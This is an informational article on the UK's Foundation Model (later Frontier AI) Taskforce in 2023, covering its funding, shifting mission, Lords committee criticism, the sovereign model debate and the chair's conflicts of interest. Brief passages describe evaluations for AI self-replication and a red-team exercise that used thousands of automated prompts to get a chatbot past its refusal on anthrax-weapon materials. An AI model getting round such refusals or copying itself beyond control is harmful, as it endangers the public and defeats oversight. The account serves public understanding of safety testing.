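# The UK Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023

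## Background: what the Taskforce was and when it existed

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a small unit inside the British government where researchers and civil servants worked on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It focused at first on how Britain could build and use these systems safely, and increasingly on the dangers they might pose. Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for it in April 2023, named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair in June, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. On 2 November 2023 the government, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, put it "on a permanent footing" as the AI Safety Institute, which has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The Taskforce lasted a little over six months from the announcement of its funding, and about four and a half months from the announcement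 of its chair.

The Taskforce was always part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described it as "a start-up inside government", but also as "functionally a part of" DSIT, which then employed roughly 1,500 civil servants. Ministers said they had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's supply of Covid-19 vaccines. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government used the same model when it announced an "AI Taskforce" under Lord Vallance, in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. This is a new body, created to direct AI strategy and spread the use of AI through public services. The successor to the 2023 Taskforce is the AI Security Institute.

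### From ChatGPT to a taskforce

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four months the British government had announced a taskforce in response. Before the announcement, in February 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It took over parts of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and was to absorb the Government Office for Science as well. Its Secretary of State, who was responsible for AI, received a permanent seat on the National Security Council, where ministers discuss defence and intelligence.

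The taskforce first appeared in the Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023, which updated the UK government's 2021 review of security, defence and foreign policy after the invasion of Ukraine. Much of the document concerns deterrence, energy supply and cyber security. In its last section, on strategic advantage, ministers named five priority technologies: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology. In a paragraph on AI, they wrote that ChatGPT and Google's announcement of a rival chatbot, Bard, had shown the "powerful potential" of foundation models, and that a new "government-industry task force" would help keep the UK at the forefront.

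According to that paragraph, the taskforce would report to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State for DSIT, advise ministers directly, and advance "sovereign capability", meaning Britain's ability to build or run foundation models without depending on foreign companies. One of its first jobs would be to work out its mission and rank the options for investment. Ministers had not yet given it a budget, chair or starting date, and the paragraph contains nothing about testing models for danger.

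People in the industry were asking for something like the taskforce before it was announced. The month before the announcement, Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT, told a group of MPs that the UK was in an "AI arms race". He said the country should have its own national investment in large language models, the kind of foundation model that works with text, or risk losing out to the large technology companies and possibly to China. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, included his warning in its coverage of the announcement, but this does not show that the warning led to the taskforce.

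The government handled AI regulation separately from the Taskforce. Its white paper on the subject, also published in March 2023, proposed five principles to govern AI. By September, according to a ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), existing regulators such as the Competition and Markets Authority had begun to act in line with these principles on their own initiative. The Taskforce was to supply the government with expertise and evidence, and had no role in deciding what companies could lawfully sell.

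On 24 April, a week after the Cabinet had discussed AI, Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, committed £100 million in "initial start-up funding" to the body and named it the Foundation Model Taskforce, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Sunak set out his concern about the risks most fully in a speech at the Royal Society in late October. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* summarises the speech as citing warnings from the intelligence community about AI-supported biochemical weapons, cyber-attacks, disinformation and, in the most unlikely but extreme case, a complete loss of human control over AI. The government's view of ChatGPT had also changed, from evidence of potential in March to "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in November, when Donelan's foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) used that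 phrase for its release and stressed the surprise it caused.

### Foundation models, frontier AI and ways of testing them

The Taskforce's two names refer to overlapping classes of AI system. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), written for the summit the UK government held that November, follows Stanford University in defining foundation models as models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The standard example is the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained it further to respond to requests. The same model can draft a letter or correct a computer program. A narrow AI system, by contrast, does only one task or a few, such as looking for tumours in scans.

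Most frontier AI models are foundation models, at the top end of that class. The government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, met that definition when the Taskforce took its second name in September. It no longer does, because the standard rises with each better model. The great majority of foundation models fall well short of the frontier, so the new name considerably narrowed the Taskforce's stated subject. In the document that set out the definition, the government said that it was still working out where the frontier lay, and it kept some narrow systems within the summit's scope in case they had dangerous capabilities.

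An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that bears on safety. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, and it became one of the Taskforce's first partners. ARC Evals was looking for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning whether a model with the right tools, left to itself, could obtain money and computing power, copy itself onto other machines and cope when something went wrong. The useful result of such a test is a description of which steps the model managed and where it got stuck.

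In its plan for the Taskforce's successor, the government wrote that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities, and that their goal was not to designate any system as "safe". Part of the difficulty is that when a model fails to complete a dangerous task under test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way or given it poor tools, whereas a success shows that the model can do it. The plan listed the risk of underestimating a system in this way as a research problem for the new institute.

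In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix weaknesses before someone else finds them. A 2026 New York Times report, which appeared in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, describes how the Taskforce's successor, the AI Security Institute, does this. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials with instructions. The test measured how well the refusal held up. Determining whether the instructions would have worked would require an evaluation of the model's knowledge of biology.

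### When it began and when it ended

Claims about how fast the Taskforce moved depend on which start date is used. DSIT's press release of 7 September, *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce*, said the Taskforce had launched 11 weeks earlier. The ministerial statement of 19 September said its chair, Ian Hogarth, had been appointed 12 weeks earlier, and the second progress report, of 30 October, said the Taskforce was 18 weeks old (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). These counts give start dates between 22 and 27 June, a few days after the government announced Hogarth's appointment on 18 June in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They therefore leave out the two months after the funding announcement, when the government had asked Matt Clifford, chair of the state research-funding agency ARIA, to advise on the Taskforce's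 development until it had a chair. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, an article in the trade publication Civil Service World, dated the Taskforce's creation to April.

From June onwards the Taskforce worked towards the first global summit on AI safety, which Sunak was to host on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society were to attend. The June announcement made safety research before the summit a key focus for the new chair.

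In October 2023 the government announced contracts with three more organisations, Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific. The evidence is consistent with publication on 18 or 19 October, and the exact day is unimportant. Advai's post by Carruthers (2023), *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce*, is dated 18 October and links to the government's notice. But the press release inside the post is dated 23 October, and Advai has since updated the page, so the date at the top is weak evidence by itself. *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), posted on the North East Technology Park's website under the same headline as the government's notice, is dated 19 October. The Taskforce's second progress report mentions a "recent update on GOV.UK" and lists all three organisations as partners, but doesn't give a day.

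Sunak announced the Taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), on 26 October, and the government launched it and published its functions on 2 November. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee dated the same day, Donelan (2023) described the change as a "transition" of the Taskforce into a more permanent structure. AISI's website also gives Frontier AI Taskforce as the institute's original name. Hogarth stayed on as chair, but Markson reported on 3 November that DSIT had kept the parts of the Taskforce's mission that concerned public services and national AI capability.

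| Date in 2023 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | Ministers announce a task force on foundation models in the Integrated Review Refresh | UK government |
| 24 April | Ministers commit an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce | UK government |
| 18 June | Ministers name Ian Hogarth as chair | UK government |
| 7 September | The Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce, announces an advisory board of seven and its first partners, and publishes its first progress report | Frontier AI Taskforce |
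| 18 or 19 October | The government announces contracts with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific | Carruthers; North East Technology Park |
| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute | Donelan |
| 30 October | The Taskforce publishes its second progress report and names two more partners, which brings the total to eleven | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November | Sunak hosts the Bletchley summit; on its second day the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | UK government |

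Most of the evidence about these months comes from the people responsible for the Taskforce. Ministers and their officials wrote the press releases, the parliamentary statement and the letter to the Lords. GOV.UK, the government's website, files both progress reports under "Independent report", but the web page for the second, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), names the Taskforce's own chair as the author. Hogarth also gave evidence in public on 12 September to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry, where peers rather than officials chose the questions. The partner organisations published their own notices, which also served as advertising. The trade press covered the main announcements, largely from official statements, and AISI (2024) later published Hogarth's recollections of his first year. DSIT's annual accounts cover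 the spending.

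## What the government's announcements said it was for

Between April and September 2023 the government explained the Taskforce's purpose at length four times: in press releases on 24 April and 18 June, a progress report on 7 September, and a written statement to Parliament on 19 September. Ministers initially emphasised a national capability in foundation models, economic growth and better public services. By September they were putting the testing of dangerous systems first. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on an inquiry to which Hogarth gave evidence, describes the same shift.

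These announcements are good evidence of what ministers intended and which aims they wanted the public to notice, but weak evidence of what the staff did, partly because some appeared before the work had started.

### April: British capability and public services

On 24 April the UK government gave the Taskforce the aims of securing sovereign capability in foundation models and spreading the use of safe and reliable models across the economy. Ministers justified the funding mostly on economic grounds. They cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity, and a prediction that the technology would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade. Their examples of the benefits were faster diagnosis and drug discovery in healthcare, and more time for teachers to teach.

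The £100 million was to pay for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", meaning some of what models need to run and AI tools for public services. Ministers hoped this spending would create openings for British companies. They expected the first pilots in public services within six months, by late October. The Taskforce was also to help steer about £900 million of separate funding for computing power, so that a new supercomputer and a shared research facility would strengthen British work on foundation models.

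Safety was already one of the Taskforce's stated aims in April. Donelan called the safety and reliability of these systems "the greatest capability we can develop" and promised that the Taskforce would prioritise both. Her reason was that businesses and the public would adopt the technology only if they had confidence in it. Ministers did not yet mention testing companies' models for dangerous abilities.

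The announcements also left it unclear whether the Taskforce would build its own model. The day after the announcement, The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) said that it would "develop foundation models". The government had said it would develop their safe and reliable *use*, a much smaller undertaking. *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*, in the public-sector trade publication UKAuthority, instead highlighted the early focus on public services. In May an MP asked what ministers were doing to support the development of large language models. The written answer from the minister Paul Scully, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), pointed to the Taskforce and its job of "accelerating the UK's capability". Anyone following the coverage that spring could reasonably have expected a British model, although ministers had not promised one.

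### June to September: safety research comes first

When the UK government named Hogarth as chair on 18 June, eleven days after Sunak announced the summit, it put safety research first. The Taskforce would study the risks of AI and inform the development of international "guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. The government did not mention sovereign capability, procurement or the pilots, all prominent in April. Ministers still wanted the Taskforce to "help build UK capabilities in foundation models", but in the same sentence they tied those capabilities to the models' safety problems. The only mention of public services was in Sunak's remarks on the benefits of AI in general.

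In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, published in September, Hogarth said the Prime Minister had given the taskforce the mission of building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". As examples of such risk, he said that a system approaching human ability at writing software could make cyber-attacks more dangerous, and that one that becomes better at modelling biology could do the same for biological threats. He said the taskforce had been renamed because of these risks.

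In April ministers used "capability" to mean the country's ability to develop and use foundation models. Hogarth later used it to mean the government's ability to work directly on frontier models and assess their dangers. He mentioned everyday uses mainly when introducing an advisory board member, a practising GP who had seen chatbots affect medical diagnosis, and he did not mention the pilots or sovereign capability.

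Ministers still included the original purpose when they described the Taskforce to Parliament twelve days later, although it was absent from the new name and this report. In a written statement on 19 September (HCWS1054), they said the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk. They listed three tasks for its researchers and civil servants: to develop safety research capabilities, to "strengthen UK AI capability", and to deliver public-sector uses of frontier models. The second and third are the April aims in shorter form. Ministers also described the £100 million, as they had in April, as money to help Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI.

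Part of the difference may come from the intended readers. Hogarth's report was also a recruitment notice. He twice invited AI researchers to apply, and he wanted people interested in the technical assessment of risk. Ministers wrote the statement for Parliament, to which they had to account for money they had announced for other purposes. The remit had not formally narrowed, and in November the government still called public-sector use and British capability "core parts of the Taskforce's mission".

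### What happened to the pilots

Ministers had allowed six months for the first public-service pilots. That period ended around 24 October 2023, and there is no sign that the Taskforce launched any. The June press release and the first progress report did not mention the pilots. The statement of 19 September, five weeks before the deadline, described the delivery of public-sector uses as still to come.

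In February 2024, Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, put it to Donelan that the £100 million Taskforce had started as a way to seize an opportunity, with sovereign capabilities among its aims, and that by the autumn this "seemed to have dropped down the agenda" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Donelan had good reason to mention a pilot if there had been one, but she instead described a new AI incubator, a unit that worked on AI in public services from the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. Earlier in the hearing she had listed government money for AI in education and £100 million for AI in healthcare, without crediting either to the Taskforce.

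The government's written reply to the committee's report was similar. Donelan (2024) assigned the public-sector work to the incubator and to the Central Digital and Data Office, another Cabinet Office unit, and said the incubator would "deliver meaningful improvements in the short term". The incubator reported directly to Downing Street, much as the Taskforce's chair had. Donelan listed £100 million for the AI Safety Institute among the government's investments in AI.

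The committee noted that public bodies began trying out services based on large language models in this period, such as CogStack, a tool for working with healthcare data. Most likely, the Taskforce did not launch the pilots ministers had publicly promised, and the job passed to other units after the deadline. Ministers had several occasions to claim credit for the pilots and did not. The Taskforce might still have given some of the trials help that nobody announced.

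### The argument for concentrating on frontier risks

Hogarth's main argument for the narrower focus was that a neutral party had to develop the tests. Without one, he wrote in September, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, so it has more reason than an outsider to choose lenient tests or read the results generously.

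ARC Evals, an organisation outside the AI companies, had already tested frontier models, but it was small, relied on the companies' cooperation, and lacked a government's knowledge of biological weapons and cyber-attacks. The state had that knowledge but almost nobody who could apply it to AI. When Hogarth arrived, he found only one frontier AI researcher in DSIT. Supporters of the new focus could reasonably argue that this gap was more serious than any shortage of AI pilot projects in hospitals and schools, where companies were already keen to sell their products.

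Hogarth also told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he saw "a certain urgency to the national security challenge", and that the government should deal with it before turning to the opportunities. This is less convincing as a reason to delay the rest of the remit, because the public-service work needed different people from the security work. The government could have done both at once, as it had planned to in April.

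Cost is a better reason for testing models rather than building them. Donelan told the committee in February 2024 that no government could match what companies such as Meta spend each year on computing power. A budget of £100 million would buy very little in a race to build the most capable models, but it could pay for a large team of testers, provided the companies let them study the models.

The government still supported AI adoption and innovation through other public programmes while the Taskforce focused on safety. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the work remained balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Peers found some support for her view in university research funding, AI fellowships, a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI, and BridgeAI, a programme to help businesses adopt the technology.

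### The Lords committee's criticism

In its report of 2 February 2024, the committee nonetheless concluded that the government was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It had heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. One witness, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall, thought AI safety was important but said the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. In her view, skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors were becoming lower priorities. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, told the committee that large technology companies had done much to shape the narrow view of risk behind the summit.

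The committee argued that the narrow focus could damage safety work itself. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, an AI company, told peers that the skills people gain from working on commercial models are often those AI safety needs most. If Britain has few companies and laboratories building models, its best people go abroad, and the government then struggles to hire anyone who can test the models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that a country in this position would also lose influence over international standards.

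The Taskforce's first months give this argument a little support. By September it had recruited people with experience at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which suggests that a strong local industry helps. But it had also recruited from American organisations, such as the non-profits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, so a government can evidently draw on expertise from other countries, at least for a while and on a small scale. Eleven weeks of hiring was too little to tell whether a government could keep such people for years without a thriving AI industry nearby.

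The committee wanted faster action on present harms where language models make existing crimes easier and cheaper, including cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. It also asked for better protection against discrimination and misuse of personal data. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and judged one unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It thought concerns about a global threat to human life were exaggerated.

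The committee and the Taskforce were closer on this than the word "narrow" suggests. The committee listed cyber-attacks among the immediate dangers, and Hogarth gave them as one of his two examples in September. Peers called the lack of agreed warning signs of a catastrophe a blind spot that needed immediate attention. They wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models because they thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies, and the Taskforce was the part of government preparing to design such tests. The committee was criticising the balance of the government's whole AI policy, and its report gives little reason to think that the Taskforce's testing was a mistake.

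In February 2024, Baroness Harding asked Donelan whether the new institute should concentrate on the nearer risks. Donelan refused to rank them. She argued that nobody knew when a given danger would arrive, since the next models might bring it within two months, and that it would be irresponsible to prepare only for the harms already visible. This was a reasonable argument for watching every category of risk, but it did not answer Harding's question about how to divide a limited team between them.

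The committee also worried about competition. It thought Britain risked becoming dependent on a few foreign technology companies, and that those companies might come to influence the officials who were supposed to oversee them, a problem known as regulatory capture. It was also uneasy about who was advising ministers. In July 2023 the government disbanded the AI Council, whose job had included promoting the growth and use of AI in Britain. On 9 September it disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, two days after the Taskforce announced a board weighted towards AI research and national security. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that the government needed to be more agile and denied that it was losing interest in responsible innovation. The committee asked for the AI Safety Institute's advisers to include ethicists and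 social scientists.

The argument over competition continued by letter in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must 'go beyond' current approach to LLMs*, Stowell told Donelan that guarding against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests", and that the government should build competition into its AI policies. Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that promoting competition was already a core aim of digital regulation and that a bill then before Parliament would strengthen the competition authority. She also argued that bringing technical experts into government had improved its understanding of AI without compromising its impartiality. The Taskforce added to the risk of capture but also helped to reduce it, because officials who can't assess a model themselves have to rely on the company's account of it.

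Ministers never accepted that they had chosen safety over opportunity. Donelan called them "two sides of the same coin" and said the government had changed its approach "slightly in terms of the machinery of government", by moving some of the work between units. Camrose had gone a little further in November 2023, when he admitted that the tone of the government's work had veered between innovation and risk. The committee based its timeline of the change largely on official announcements, which are strong evidence of a change in emphasis but can't refute McLean's claim that the underlying work had stayed balanced.

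### Whether Britain should have its own model

Critics who thought the government had given up on a British model could point to several proposals from early 2023. In February, Sir Tony Blair, a former prime minister, and Lord Hague, a former foreign secretary, argued in a joint report that a domestic capability could support future public services and reduce reliance on outside suppliers. In April, the AI Council proposed a "proving ground", a national facility where researchers and practitioners could work together on using AI models for public priorities.

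Others doubted that a British competitor to the leading models was worth the cost. In autumn 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* examined what problems such models could solve for government and whether better tools already existed. In *Public sector use of AI guidance on use of foundation models*, the lawyer Alex Fallon quotes a report, apparently this one, as finding that a public rival to GPT-4 was "unlikely to unlock significant public value at proportionate cost". The report recommended that public bodies act as "fast followers", adopting tools after others had tried them.

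The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee compared three ways for the government to get its own model. Buying a finished commercial product would be quick and cheap, but would give officials little control over safety, bias and data privacy, and would leave them dependent on the seller. Building one from scratch would give the most control, but would require an expensive and risky research project that the committee thought government was poorly suited to run. The committee preferred a middle option, in which an outside company would build the model to the government's safety and ethical standards and license it to run on secure government computers. Departments could then adapt smaller versions to their own needs. The committee recommended only that the government explore this option.

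It also collected estimates of the cost. Epoch, a research group, estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for a large language model would cost $300 million to $600 million. Renting enough computing power to train one might cost $40 million to $100 million. The Taskforce's £100 million, then worth about $125 million, might have covered one training run on rented machines, with little left for staff, data or a second attempt, but it could not have paid for the infrastructure. If ministers had used the money for a sovereign model, they would probably have had to find more or settle for one well behind the frontier.

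Camrose told the committee in November 2023 that he could see the advantages of a sovereign model "in principle" but would wait for evidence. At the February hearing, Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared with Donelan, said a state-backed model might make sense if it suited particular public services especially well or helped some groups of people to use them. But he also said that private models were improving quickly, and that it might be better to tune an existing one for the public sector. Donelan added that a British model could have national security benefits, and left the question to the incubator.

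The UK government gave its answer on 2 May 2024, in its *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'*. Ministers wrote that developing a sovereign language model was unsuitable "at this stage" and might not be feasible, because the market was immature and changing very fast. They also pointed to the cost of the infrastructure, and said the government was working to improve openly available models for its own use. The change of focus in 2023 had pushed the question aside without settling it, so this was the first clear decision against a British model. It came six months after the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

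Peers returned to the idea of a sovereign capability in November 2024, under a new government, in the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). Lord Knight asked whether Britain had already "missed the boat" on frontier language models, and whether it would do better to build public services on models made by others. He still wanted the government to explore a sovereign capability, particularly for the public sector. Lord Tarassenko more specifically proposed a British model that would be independent of closed commercial models such as OpenAI's and trained on linked NHS records, which cover most of the healthcare of 98 per cent of the population. This would use data that other countries lack, and it avoids the objection that Britain can't afford to compete with the largest companies on general-purpose systems.

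Later ministers have taken much the same position. Kanishka Narayan, who has since become AI minister, told a House of Commons committee that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model. He wanted to focus on other kinds of AI, including computer vision and systems for discovering drugs and materials.

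## The chair, the advisory board and the rules they worked under

### Ian Hogarth and his essay on the AI race

Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair from June 2023, had spent his career starting and funding technology companies. He studied AI at Cambridge and then co-founded Songkick, a service that helps people find concerts, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government's AI taskforce*. Warner Music bought Songkick in 2017, according to PYMNTS's *UK's AI Taskforce Has a New Head*. Hogarth later co-founded Plural, which invests in young technology companies, and Tech Monitor reported that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. Since 2018 he and Nathan Benaich had also written the annual State of AI Report, which covers AI research, business, politics and safety. He knew the field well, but he also owned shares in several companies whose work the Taskforce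 would have to study.

In April 2023, less than two weeks before ministers announced the Taskforce's funding, the Financial Times published Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". The race was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In a passage quoted in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he warned that God-like AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He wanted companies to work together instead of competing, accept some government oversight, and spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He also urged legislators to question the heads of the AI laboratories under oath, and proposed an international AGI research agency modelled on the particle physics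 laboratory CERN. According to a press column on the website Today in the Markets, the agency was meant to end the race between private companies.

Hogarth explained some of the reasoning behind this view to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September. He said that over the previous decade, the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million, and investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. He thought computing power might grow another million-fold in the next decade, and that people underestimate this kind of growth because they don't naturally think in exponentials.

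The growth in computing power can be measured, and most of the disagreement is about the forecast of how much danger it will bring. A critic could also accept the forecast but doubt the remedy, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Hogarth's proposed agency would deal with this problem only if the main governments agreed to it and could make their companies comply.

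He did not oppose the technology. *FT We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the end of the essay, where he wrote about his younger sister Rosemary, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015. His family had hoped a new treatment would come in time, and he said he understood why people want to believe that a superhuman intelligence could solve such problems.

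As chair of the Taskforce, Hogarth could not order a company to pause, and the government had not adopted his proposal for an international agency. But he could work toward something else the essay had asked for, a government that could oversee the companies with some understanding of what they were building.

### His appointment

Matt Clifford, the ARIA chair who advised on the Taskforce before Hogarth arrived, had also co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company that helps people start technology businesses. It is unclear what he did for the Taskforce that spring. The earliest departmental post listed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* began on 1 August 2023, when he became the Prime Minister's representative for the summit.

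The government announced Hogarth's appointment on Sunday 18 June, a few days after he started. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives his start date as 12 June in one place and 14 June in another. The department describes him as a direct appointee of the Secretary of State. Ministers can fill such posts without the open competition that most public appointments require, and the June announcement doesn't mention a competition. The post was unpaid, and Hogarth did it alongside his day job. He reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, who was Chloe Smith when he started and Michelle Donelan by September.

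People in the British technology industry mostly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. James Clough, co-founder of the legal AI company Robin AI, told UKTN (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce*) that Hogarth understood the technology and knew how to build organisations and spot talent. Ed Stacey, an investor at IQ Capital, was "cautiously supportive". He worried the Taskforce might adopt a closed certification system like the one for medicines, which he thought would slow innovation. He wanted the Taskforce to develop ways of measuring safety first.

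### His shares in AI companies

Hogarth's investments created a conflict of interest. He could gain if the Taskforce's tests made a company he partly owned look safe or its rivals look dangerous, and he might learn about unreleased models before other investors did. When the UK government announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to steps that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. It did not name the companies, but it promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work developed.

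Hogarth told the Lords committee that he and Sarah Munby, the department's Permanent Secretary (its most senior civil servant), had gone through every investment he had made and decided which fell within the Taskforce's scope. He called the result "reasonably expensive", since he was giving up valuable shares to do an unpaid job.

The department's register later named four holdings within that scope:

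- Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude
- Stability AI, a British company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion
- Conjecture, an AI safety company
- Lakera, which makes security tools for AI systems

Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He kept a shareholding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department had judged it out of scope.

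The agreement fixed the sale price at what the shares were worth in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value. This was sensible because the sales took time. Tech Monitor had reported in June that he would sell before taking over, but on 12 September he was still waiting for the process to finish. On 19 October Munby wrote that she and Hogarth "are putting in place" the measures for each holding, so some of the protections were incomplete for at least four months.

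The other terms barred Hogarth from taking part in any decision to buy from a company in which he held a financial interest, and from passing on confidential information he learned as chair. He continued to work for Plural, but withdrew from its decisions about buying or selling stakes in companies directly within the scope. The terms made an exception for funds in which he was only a passive minority investor. They dealt well with direct financial gain, but no such agreement can remove a long-standing investor's friendships with founders or his general sympathy for start-ups.

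Faculty most needs a fuller explanation. The Taskforce hired the company in October 2023, and the register doesn't include the date Hogarth sold his shares. If he still owned them when the Taskforce was choosing Faculty, he should have taken no part in the decision. He may well have followed the rule, but the department has not published a record of when he stood aside, so outsiders can't check.

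They could check even less at the time. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, told Hogarth in September that conflicts were inevitable with an appointment like his and that publishing the details would protect him. He said he would welcome the scrutiny, and she wrote to the department on 22 September. In her reply, Munby described the general approach and offered a meeting, but said the signed agreement was "commercially sensitive" and should not be made public.

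She had a fair reason to keep some of it private, because buyers who knew that Hogarth had to sell could have offered him less. But this doesn't explain why she withheld the rules on procurement and confidentiality, which wouldn't have helped a buyer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published the register on 18 October 2024, almost exactly a year after her letter.

Because of this delay, the public had no official list showing Hogarth's stake in Stability AI when he spoke about the company at the September hearing. He sat beside its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, who welcomed his appointment. When the discussion turned to AI models that companies release for anyone to use and modify, Hogarth praised some of Stability AI's work but pointed out that the company also had commercial reasons for its openness. His remarks were balanced, but without an official list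 the public could not easily take his stake into account when judging them.

### The External Advisory Board

On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce named seven people to its External Advisory Board, with Clifford as vice-chair.

| Field | Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of Mila, an AI research institute; joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award |
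| AI research | Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC); earlier ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI |
| National security | Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| National security | Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security |
| National security | Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security; former venture capital investor |
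| Medicine | Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners |
| The summit | Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit; chair of ARIA |

Despite the board's name, three of its seven members were serving government officials, and Clifford was working for the Prime Minister on the summit. This made the board less useful as an independent critic of the government. It was better suited to Hogarth's main purpose of bringing people who understood frontier models together with people who had spent their careers defending the country against cyber and biological attacks. He told peers that, until then, companies had been trying to work out the national security implications of their models alone.

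At the same hearing, Baroness Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. It also had no social scientist, lawyer, trade unionist or specialist in discrimination or privacy. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reports that in the same week the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce to push for laws protecting workers, with experts in law, technology, politics, human resources and the voluntary sector.

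Hogarth had said that Britain handled fertility treatment well in the 1980s because it had enough public expertise, and had mentioned the Warnock report, which led to the law on embryo research. Harding replied that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist, and doubted that AI researchers alone could design good safeguards, since advances in science often come from several disciplines working together.

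Hogarth answered that the Taskforce was only 11 weeks old and would announce more advisers. He said Stokes-Lampard could speak for ordinary users, such as a patient who arrives at the surgery having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He also argued that national security has everyday consequences, citing the WannaCry cyber-attack, which he said had cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts.

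His last point is a good one, but it doesn't fill the gap Harding had identified. A GP can describe what happens to patients, and Collins had worked on online harms, but neither had the job of asking whether a model treats people fairly or who should decide which risks are acceptable. These questions matter even for a body focused on security, because somebody has to judge how much danger is too much. The Taskforce could have added one or two specialists in these questions to its board of seven without slowing its technical work.

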